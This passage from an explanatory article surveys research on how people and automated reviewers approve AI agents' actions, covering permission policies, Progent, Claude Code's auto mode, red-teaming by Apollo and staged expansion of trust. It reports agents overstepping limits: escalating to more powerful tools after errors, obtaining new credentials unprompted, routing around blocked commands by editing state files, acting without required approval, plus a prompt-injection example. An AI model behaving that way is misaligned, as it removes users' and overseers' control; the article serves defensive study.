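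Wu and colleagues did find that developers who inspected *diffs*, the line-by-line lists of changes to a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of request without close review. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, whereas to judge a request they have to predict the effects of something that hasn't happened yet.

### Do people refuse what they didn't ask for?

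People also approve unwanted actions for reasons other than inattention. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Each approval request described the action in plain language.

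One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10, including all 7 that overreached, to the participant. People in the third group first wrote four rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of these: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
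|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions attempted | 238 | 308 | 245 |
| Approved by the participant | 96 | 142 | 133 |
| Ran automatically | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Share blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The rules gave the weakest protection because most of them left the decision to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 overreaching actions back to the participants, who approved 133. Those approvals, rather than the automatic "allow" rules, accounted for most of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group.

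Yan can't say why people with rules approved more of the requests they saw. The groups are hard to compare here because someone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no requests in it. The overall gap of 20 percentage points between the rules and approving every action remained reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the gap between the rules and automated review did not.

In the automated-review group, the model correctly referred every overreaching action to participants, but they approved nearly half of them, so sending people the right requests doesn't ensure that they answer correctly. Having only 10 requests to answer instead of 18 also didn't make participants refuse more. Reducing the number may matter more when people would otherwise face hundreds of requests.

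Whether these approvals were mistakes depends partly on how a mistake is defined. Thirty of the 34 people who approved every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would be glad of it, and the participants authorised it by approving it. About a third of that group approved each of two actions that are harder to explain this way, buying a lounge pass and reading private messages. The simulated day also involved no real money or messages, so people had less reason to refuse.

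These participants still did much better than Anthropic's testers, blocking 60 percent of overreach when they saw every action. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, including the people, the tasks and what counted as a bad action. But Yan's participants received a few plain-language requests about a task they understood, and a designer can provide those conditions.

### What only the person knows

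The first reason to require human approval is that users know what they intended. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or changed more than they had requested (51 percent). Only 34 percent stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. An automated reviewer can recognise a destructive command from its text, but it can't tell from that text that the user wanted the old database kept until Friday because an auditor is coming.

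Sixty-five percent of the same developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to stop when their instructions were ambiguous. In these cases the developer has knowledge to contribute, and such cases are far less common than shell commands.

Supervision can also protect people from deception. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents that used websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent, often because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. As a result, they finished fewer tasks. They also reported a higher mental load and paid less attention to parts of the page that the agent wasn't using.

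Another argument for human approval is that someone has to answer for a payment or a deleted record, and a person with the right to authorise the action can take on that responsibility in a way that a model can't. But requiring approval can also lead to people being blamed for actions they had no real chance to judge. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 46 percent of developers worried about being held responsible for code they didn't fully understand or no longer felt was theirs.

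In the announcement that reported its testers' poor results, Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice is consistent with the results, because an engineer who approves two such changes a week, with time to examine each, is in a very different position from a tester answering the fiftieth request of a session. Nobody has yet measured in a comparable experiment how much better that engineer does.

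### Showing the consequence

If people approve bad actions because requests leave out what matters, better requests should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four designs to judge six harmful and six harmless requests. The first design gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the relevant ones together. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor.

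| Design | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

Harmful approvals fell from 55.0 to 24.2 percent. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Arranging those facts added about 8 percentage points, but with only 20 people per design, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point worsening.

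The better design doubled the time per decision, so 50 requests would take about 28 minutes instead of 14. People also refused slightly more harmless requests. They still approved about a quarter of the harmful ones, even though half of all the requests they saw were harmful, which gave them reason to be suspicious. When the violation depended on several linked steps, the combined statement did no better than the log, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 for each.

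Someone or something also has to work out the consequence correctly. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent made from which others, without relying on the agent's account. In a separate test, the monitor raised an alert at 107 of 120 points where an action would have broken the user's instructions. If the monitor misses a violation, the person sees a reassuring summary, which might be worse than no summary.

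### Approving a plan instead of each step

A system can also save the user's attention by asking for approval once, before the work begins. Claude Code can present a plan for the user to accept or reject, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of plans, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. People evidently engage more with plans, perhaps because a plan is about the goal, which they understand better than the commands. But the higher rejection rate doesn't mean that they catch more danger, because a user may reject a sound plan just to change a detail, and nobody has reported how many harmful plans users accept.

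Plans also give the agent a chance to ask about things it would otherwise guess. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system in which the agent has to check a plan for ambiguity before carrying it out. If an important choice is still open, such as whether a database migration should keep the old tables, the agent must ask the user before starting any work that depends on the answer.

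This approach is weak because the agent may not follow the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write plans and then gave each model its own plan as text to work from. On a set of real software faults, the models completed the planned steps in order in only 12 to 25 percent of runs, even though the test allowed extra actions between steps. The models followed longer plans less often. One model followed 22 percent of its plans with four or five steps and 6 percent of those with eight to ten.

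The models were smaller than the best available in late 2026, and leaving a plan is often reasonable when the first step turns up something new. But the user approved only the original plan. Oota and colleagues could remove most of this problem by having ordinary software, instead of the model, control the order of the steps. Even then, a step such as "update the configuration" allows many different commands. Approving a plan can establish what the user wants, but the individual commands still need a sandbox, a rule or a reviewer.

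Users can also intervene partway through. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupt them more often. It describes Amazon's Bedrock Agents service, which lets the operator confirm an action or take back control and change its details. A person who can correct "delete all records" to "delete records from before 2020" contributes more than one who can only answer yes or no.

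When changes can be held back, the person can judge their actual effects instead of predicted ones. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets an agent work freely but keeps its changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. During the run, YoloFS asks the user only about sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak. The researchers gave agents 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In 8, the agents noticed the damage in a list of changes and reversed it themselves. In the other 3, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and needed fewer answers from the user.

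### Approving exactly what runs

A careful decision doesn't help if the action changes afterwards. Suppose the coding agent opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge its changes into the main version of a project. A reviewer reads the diff, checks the test results and approves. The agent then adds one more change before merging. The log correctly records that the reviewer approved the pull request, but the reviewer never saw the version the agent merged.

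*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that closes this gap. When the reviewer approves, the system stores a record containing a *hash* of the changes, which is a short code computed from their contents that comes out different if even one character is different. The record also identifies the evidence the reviewer saw and the version of the approval rules in force. Just before the merge, a small separate program recomputes the hash and compares it with the record. It also checks that the workflow passed through the required approval and that the rules are still the same version. If any check fails, it blocks the merge and asks for a new review. If the reviewer edited the changes while approving them, the record covers the original, the edit and the result.

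The separate program must be the only holder of the password or key that permits merging. If the agent has its own copy, it can merge without the check. Microsoft's proxy provides this kind of separation by keeping real credentials outside its agent's virtual machine. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that coding agents often run commands with access to the user's own credentials.

The researchers checked part of the design on 999 artificial workflows, and the program correctly accepted or rejected all of them. They haven't compared it with the approval systems companies use today. It also can't tell whether the reviewer decided well, because someone who approves without reading produces a record as valid as someone who spends an hour on the review.

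### Testing the reviewer

An approval record can't show whether the approver was paying attention, so an organisation has to measure that separately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user catches. Anthropic's experiment did this once per tester, and a company could do it regularly with its own staff. If an engineer approves 6 of 20 planted requests to delete live data, the company knows that this approval step would let through roughly 30 percent of such requests. It can then reduce the number of requests or add another control. The planted requests must have no effect if approved, and they must be rare enough that people don't start treating every alarming request as a test.

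The same paper recommends rotating people between tasks so that they don't review for too long, choosing reviewers with the expertise to judge the work, and excluding reviewers who benefit from the approval. Many developers fail the last condition by default, because the person answering the agent's requests is usually the one waiting for it to finish.

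## Can the first permissions be written in advance or judged by a model?

A developer who doesn't want to answer every permission request can write rules before the agent starts, or use an *automated reviewer*, a separate model that allows or blocks each proposed action. With rules, anyone can read the starting set of allowed actions. With a reviewer, the starting set is whatever the reviewer would allow, and nobody can list it in advance.

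Both approaches usually aim for *least privilege*, the principle that a program or person should have only the access that the task needs. Computer security has used the principle since the 1970s, but it is unusually hard to apply to agents.

### Why nobody knows beforehand what an agent will need

A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare that list with the code. An agent has no such code to inspect, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, because it works out its steps during the task, from a request that may be vague.

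*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent connected to GitHub. To summarise one repository's open issues, the agent needs two read-only tools. If the user connects it with a broad classic access token, it gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and they work in every repository the user can access. A read-only token for that one repository would fit the task, but the next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

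An agent that is allowed to send email still needs a limit on whom it can write to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which someone has to set limits: which tools the agent can see; whether the current step needs the chosen tool; which file, recipient or amount the agent passes to that tool; how much of the result goes back to the model; and how much authority a helper agent inherits.

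Permissions that look harmless individually can also be risky in combination. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, notes that an agent without access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access to it.

There may not even be a single least set of sufficient permissions. Suppose an agent needs one customer's phone number. It could be given access to that customer's whole record, or to only the phone numbers of all customers. Neither permission contains the other, so someone has to decide which is worse. MiniScope, a system that chooses permissions for agents, settles such cases by assigning each permission a weight and computing the sufficient combination with the lowest total weight. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope's designers don't discuss whether that combination is unique.

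### Do agents choose the least powerful tool?

Broad permissions would matter less if agents reliably used the lowest-privilege tool that worked. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in 544 simulated scenarios. Each gave the agent a task and six tools that could each complete it, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. To see how agents reacted to setbacks, the researchers made the lower-privilege tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection.

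In over 30 percent of cases, six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool without first trying a less powerful one that would have been sufficient. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10 percent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Newer models have since replaced these, so the spread between models is more informative than any one figure.

GPT-5.2 chose a more powerful tool more often after setbacks. It did so immediately in only 5 cases, but in 13 cases after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Similarly, when its GitHub token expired, Microsoft's agent obtained new ones by itself. An agent that looks restrained in a test where everything works may therefore overreach when a service is down.

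Yang and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection once tools began to fail, and that further training worked better.

Tools may also do more than a task requires. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published *skills*, which are add-on packages for agents, and found that 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, took actions beyond the user's task. Something outside the agent therefore has to set and enforce the limit.

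### Who writes the policy, and what enforces it?

An agent's set of permissions is also called a policy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed systems that give each user a separate policy. It records how the user states the policy, how the system turns that statement into an internal policy, and how the system enforces it. The table leaves out approaches that only one proposal used, and it counts some proposals more than once in the same row.

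| Stage | Approaches among the 21 proposals |
|---|---|
| User states the policy | Plain language (6), a choice of fixed options (5), security labels on data (3), structured rules (2), no input from the user (5) |
| System derives its internal policy | Uses the user's policy as written (9), a model predicts it (7), a model translates it (4), ordinary software translates it (2) |
| System enforces it | Ordinary software (12), code that a model writes (4), a model's judgement (3), the user's decision at the time (3) |

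Translating a user's instruction into a rule and enforcing that rule can introduce different errors. If a user types "don't share my passport number" and a model writes a rule that omits photographs of the passport, ordinary software may enforce the rule perfectly and still let the system share a photograph showing the number. Predictable enforcement guarantees only that the system follows the rule the model wrote.

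Michael and Roesner checked whether 21 proposals demand little effort from the user, define policies formally and enforce them predictably. None did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and none came with a proof that its enforcement code was correct.

They also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. These mostly either asked the user for permission constantly or relied on a model whose decisions the user could hardly see or control. In the Claude chatbot, they set the creation of email drafts to "Needs approval", but Claude created a draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. In Claude Cowork, they couldn't find a way within the app to revoke a session's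 access to a folder. Codex had a clear switch for automated review, but it applied to every tool in the session.

### A policy the agent can't widen by itself

Progent, one of the systems in the survey, shows how precise a written rule can be. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, define a policy as a list of rules about tools and the values an agent passes to them. One of their examples, for sending messages on the workplace service Slack, amounts to this:

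allow send_slack_msg when { to == "alice" }, fallback: return an error message

The rule lets the agent send a message if the recipient is alice, and it doesn't restrict the text. When the agent proposes an action, ordinary software checks the rules that forbid it before those that allow it, and blocks the action if no rule allows it. If the action is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can try another way.

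Writing such rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a model writes the first policy from the user's request. Suppose the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. When the agent finds that the task is to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, the model proposes adding tools to read emails, look up the account and send a message. Because this enlarges the policy, Progent waits for approval by default. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is alice, the model narrows the message rule to that recipient, and Progent accepts this change automatically.

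One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. This is a *prompt injection*, text that an attacker plants where an agent will read it as a command. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt. If the injection also leads the model that updates the policy to propose a rule allowing the email, Progent detects that the rule would expand the agent's permissions and again waits for approval.

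To tell an enlargement from a narrowing, Progent uses a solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. If A(P) is the set of actions that the old policy allows and A(P′) the set that the new one allows, the update is automatic only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

For example, the old rule might let the agent read exactly 20 recent emails, and the new one any number up to 20. The solver finds that reading 5 satisfies the new rule but not the old one, so the change needs approval. The opposite change would not need approval, so the trusted region can only shrink between approvals.

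Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. Attacks succeeded in 39.9 percent of cases without Progent and in 1.0 percent with it. The first policy alone reduced this to 2.5 percent. The researchers had Progent approve every expansion of the permissions automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0 percent reflects how well the model wrote and updated the rules and doesn't depend on anyone refusing a request. If a person had made these decisions, only 6 percent of updates would have needed an answer.

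The solver compares each policy with the one before it, so it can't detect that the first policy was too broad. If the first policy let the agent message anyone on Slack, a message to a stranger would need no approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that an earlier version of Progent depended heavily on correct and complete handwritten policies for its guarantees. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as tricking a shopping agent into preferring one seller's product.

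Michael and Roesner assessed an August 2025 version of Progent. The later version described here comes close to the combination they found missing, because a model writes most of the rules for the user, the rules have an exact meaning, and ordinary software enforces them.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode relies mainly on a model's judgement. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026.

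The agent first searches the project and reads the test. The search and read tools can't change anything, so they are on a fixed list of tools that need no review. The agent then edits a source file. Auto mode also allows edits inside the project without review, because the user can inspect them later in the project's history.

Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, connections to outside services, changes to files elsewhere on the machine and the creation of helper agents. Running the test is a shell command, so the reviewer must approve it before it runs. Users can add rules that let chosen commands skip the reviewer, but auto mode does not apply any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python program.

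By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository the agent is working in. A company's own storage and internal services count as external until someone adds them to the settings. The reviewer also has more than twenty rules about what to block, such as switching off logs and running code from outside repositories. One of the few exceptions lets the agent install packages that the project already lists, but this would not cover a charting library that the agent picked by itself.

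The review has a fast and a slow stage. In the fast stage, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it allows the action, the agent proceeds. Otherwise, the model reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the fast stage, so the slow stage, which uses more compute, is rarely necessary.

In the design Anthropic described in March 2026, the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the contents of files and web pages, which could include injections. A separate check scans those contents and warns the agent if it finds any.

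If the agent cancels "job abc123", a reviewer without access to what the agent has read has no way to check whether the agent found that ID in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic gave the reviewer everything, it caught fewer overreaching actions. When Anthropic gave it only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The reviewer's main principle is that whatever the agent chose for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In the example, the agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete those whose names match a pattern. The user asked for a cleanup but may have meant only the branches on their own machine. The agent chose both the server and the pattern itself, so the reviewer should block the deletion.

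The agent then receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode returns decisions to the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

### What the reviewer got wrong in March 2026

Anthropic's first published results came from 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

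| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow stage reduced the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but it let through more dangerous ones because its reasoning sometimes overrode a correct suspicion.

The 17 percent comes from about nine misses in only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Its practical importance depends on how often agents overreach. If one action in 1,000 did so, the complete review would miss about one overreach in every 6,000 actions. It would also block almost five harmless actions for each harmful one it caught, although the agent usually just has to try again after a wrong block.

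In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated the user's consent to something related as consent to the action itself. In one case, a user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite shared history with a force push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

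The error is hard to remove because people rely on implied consent all the time. A user who asks for a bug fix has also agreed to running the tests, even if they never mentioned them. The reviewer has to accept that inference but reject the inference that "clean up" permits "overwrite", and the words alone don't always show which inference is justified.

### The August 2026 update and the Apollo tests

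Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks trying to get harmful actions past auto mode. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, in three collections covering broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. It gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and kept others for a second test.

Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent.

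Only Apollo's before-and-after comparison shows an improvement, because it used the same attacks both times. The 17 percent from March and the later 7 percent don't show a fall, because the March figure came from agents that were trying to help and went too far, while Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious. A reviewer may find theft easier to recognise than an overenthusiastic cleanup. The 11 percent of planted commands that auto mode missed in the tester study came from a third kind of test. Neither the 17 percent nor the 7 percent applies to ordinary use, as Anthropic says of the 7 percent.

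Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists open questions for such reviewers. One is what it means for a user to authorise an action during a task that runs for days. Another is when to step in. If the agent writes a risky script, the reviewer could block it immediately, before it causes any harm, or wait until the agent runs it, when there are fewer chances to stop the harm.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, an average of 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of this result. The benefit of review was easier to see in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with OpenAI's automated reviewer.

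### What independent tests found

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on 128 requests they wrote about running software systems. The requests were clear about the goal but vague about its scope or risk. The agent tried to make 253 changes, and auto mode missed 81.0 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the cause was the automatic permission for edits inside the project. The agent made 36.8 percent of the changes by editing project files, so the reviewer never saw them. In cleanup tasks, when the expected command was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Microsoft's engineers had the same problem when their agent could use a different tool to take a blocked action. Edits to a project are easy to undo only if nothing outside the project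 acts on them.

The reviewer also did badly on the other 160 changes, missing 70.3 percent of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9 percent of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues chose these requests to be difficult and say that their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. Their test also predates the changes Anthropic reported in August. But vague requests are common, and they are the cases for which Anthropic wrote the principle that the agent's own choices are unauthorised.

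Tests of this kind count only the actions an agent attempts. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead measured what a permission system would have allowed. In one task, the agent has to update a tenant's rent payment. At each step, the test program also checks whether the permission system would allow actions that the task doesn't need, such as redirecting another regular payment to a stranger. An attacker could exploit any such permission, even if no agent has tried to use it yet.

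Their score weights each unnecessary action by the harm it could do, from 1 for a reversible read to 27 for an irreversible payment. Suppose a program requests ten unnecessary reads and one payment to a stranger, with a total weight of 37. A system that allows all the reads and blocks the payment scores 10/37, or 27 percent. One that blocks the reads and allows the payment scores 73 percent, although it blocks ten of the 11 actions.

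Sharma and colleagues applied this to five systems, including Progent and auto mode, on 97 tasks from AgentDojo. The amount of unnecessary access varied widely. Two systems had almost identical scores, but the slightly stricter one let the agent complete 37 percentage points more of its tasks. Tighter permissions therefore don't have to make an agent less useful. The scores also changed when a different model made the decisions, and when the researchers repeated the same questions.

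### Fixed rules or a reviewer that reads context?

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, however persuasive an injection is, and engineers can test it before the agent starts. But it can refer only to what its language can express. It can block a named file, for example, but can't recognise a password inside an ordinary one. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that developers had written for Claude Code in plain language, such as "never commit secrets". An automated classifier estimated that Claude Code's built-in permission rules could express 16.6 percent of them, and human checking supported a much lower figure.

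Overly narrow rules also encourage people to write broader ones. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent had rules that were almost as broad, such as one allowing every Python program.

A reviewer can take account of the user's request, so it can allow a deletion in one session and block the same deletion in another. But nobody can say beforehand what it will decide, even when its instructions are strict. Anthropic has added "hard denies", categories such as leaking private data that the reviewer should never approve, whatever the user says. The reviewer still has to determine whether an action belongs to one of these categories, whereas a sandbox that blocks the network does so without classifying the action.

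It makes sense to use fixed rules for limits that hold in every task, such as never touching the live database, and a reviewer for decisions that depend on the request. Progent supports permanent rules that take priority over the ones its model writes, so a mistake by the model can't override them.

Like human approvers, both rules and reviewers can be misled by a command whose text doesn't show what it will do. On many projects, the command "make clean" deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, describe a project where it also deletes the source code and its history. Neither a rule that matches the command's text nor a reviewer that doesn't see file contents can tell the two cases apart.

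The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's environment and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason.

Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that destroyed a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in 35.3 to 94.1 percent with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0 percent of the harmless twins. On 682 other tasks, the harm rate was 6.7 percent with Caper and at least 14.8 percent with the other systems. The six systems included auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so the results don't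 measure the version that Anthropic's customers use.

Caper can undo only what happens inside its copy, so it switches off outgoing network access during the trial run. If a command tries to contact a payment service, Caper can report the attempt but not what the payment would have done, so the reviewer still has to judge actions like that from a description.

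## When should the trusted region be enlarged?

The initial trusted region is usually too small for all the work a system could do, so someone has to decide when to enlarge it. *Staged expansion* means enlarging the region in steps, each of which requires evidence. During a *stage*, the system has a fixed range of permitted actions and a fixed amount of supervision. Before the stage begins, the people in charge should decide what evidence will end it, who will judge that evidence, and what would return the system to an earlier stage.

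When SafeOpt tunes the robot arm, a formula largely determines when to enlarge the trusted region, because the Lipschitz constant determines how far beyond the tested settings a good result applies. Nobody has such a constant for a coding agent or a driverless car, so a person has to judge how far the evidence extends.

Enlarging the trusted region can mean letting the system do more, or supervising what it already does less closely. A failure is easier to explain if only one of these has changed. If a developer lets the coding agent into a second repository and stops reading its diffs in the same week, a later fault could come from the unfamiliar code or from the missing check.

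Different actions in the same job may also need different stages. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) gives the example of an agent that removes phishing messages from a company's mailboxes. The agent can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently remove a legitimate message. Zeltser proposes a table in which security teams record how independently an agent may take each kind of action, who answers for it, and which events reopen the decision. Each row has an expiry date, so somebody has to renew the permission even if nothing has gone wrong.

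### What a clean record shows

The usual evidence for enlarging a trusted region is a series of trials without a failure. Suppose an agent has taken a certain kind of action n times and never failed. If the trials are independent and each has the same unknown probability p of failure, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value that would make a clean record only 5 percent likely:

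(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or one in 10,000 |

The record can't rule out any failure rate below the limit, including zero. Whether the limit is low enough depends partly on how often the agent will act. An agent that has passed 500 trials in a row could still have a failure rate of 0.6 percent, which at 200 actions a day means more than one failure a day on average.

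A single failure in 100 trials raises the limit from 3 to about 4.7 percent. A team that restarts the count after each failure and keeps testing until it sees 100 successes in a row will eventually promote a bad agent. An agent that fails 3 percent of the time needs about 670 trials, on average, to produce such a run. The team can avoid this by fixing the number of trials in advance and continuing to count old failures unless it has found and corrected their cause.

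### When the count does not apply

The 3/n limit applies only to actions like those in the trials. Suppose the coding agent has a clean record of 1,000 actions, of which 990 read files and 10 deleted them. The limit for all the actions together is 0.3 percent, but the limit for deletions alone is 26 percent. If the agent then moves to a project where half its actions are deletions, the 0.3 percent limit no longer applies.

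Repetition can also make a record look like stronger evidence than it is. A hundred runs of the same test command on an unchanged project are closer to one trial than to a hundred, because whatever made the first run succeed probably made the others succeed too.

An update to the model starts a new trial record. Twenty clean trials of the new version give an upper limit of 14 percent on its failure rate, however well the old version did. The old results are still evidence about the new version if the two behave alike, but someone has to establish that they do. If the supplier updates the model every month and 500 trials take a year, no version will complete them before it is replaced.

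Finally, people may not notice the failures. If reviewers notice each failure with probability d, a clean record limits only the rate of *noticed* failures, and the limit on all failures becomes

3 ÷ (n × d)

Anthropic's paid testers noticed 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. With reviewers like these, 500 apparently clean trials would give a limit of 3 ÷ (500 × 0.136), or 4.4 percent, which is about seven times the figure in the table.

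### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The system examines photographs of the patient's face and answers to a questionnaire, and it can choose only from preapproved treatments. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it prescribes only treatments applied to the skin and doesn't handle severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) sets out the company's terms for reducing supervision:

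| Patients | What physicians check | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it | 4 weeks |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

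To reach the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology describes more frequent reviews, daily for the second group and weekly for the later sample.

This is staged expansion with most of its parts written down in advance. The range of treatments stays the same while supervision falls, so a rise in problems would probably come from the missing checks or a change in the patients.

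If none of the first 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the upper limit on the rate of such events is 3 percent. But that result reflects both the AI and the physicians, who can stop a bad prescription before it reaches anyone. The agreement rate is more informative about the AI alone. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10 percent. The physicians also see the AI's choice before giving their own opinion, so one who skims will tend to agree.

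After 500 patients without a serious event, the limit is 0.6 percent, which would still allow 60 serious events among 10,000 patients. That would be a poor guarantee for a powerful drug, but it is more reasonable here because the company chose a condition with well-understood, low-risk treatments, and the AI can't prescribe anything else. Most of the assurance comes from that list of treatments, and the trials mainly test whether the system chooses from it sensibly.

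The monthly sample is more likely to reveal common faults than rare ones. If the AI mistakes another skin condition for acne in five patients a month, and none of them reports a side effect, a 10 percent sample has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one of them. The physician would still have to recognise the mistake.

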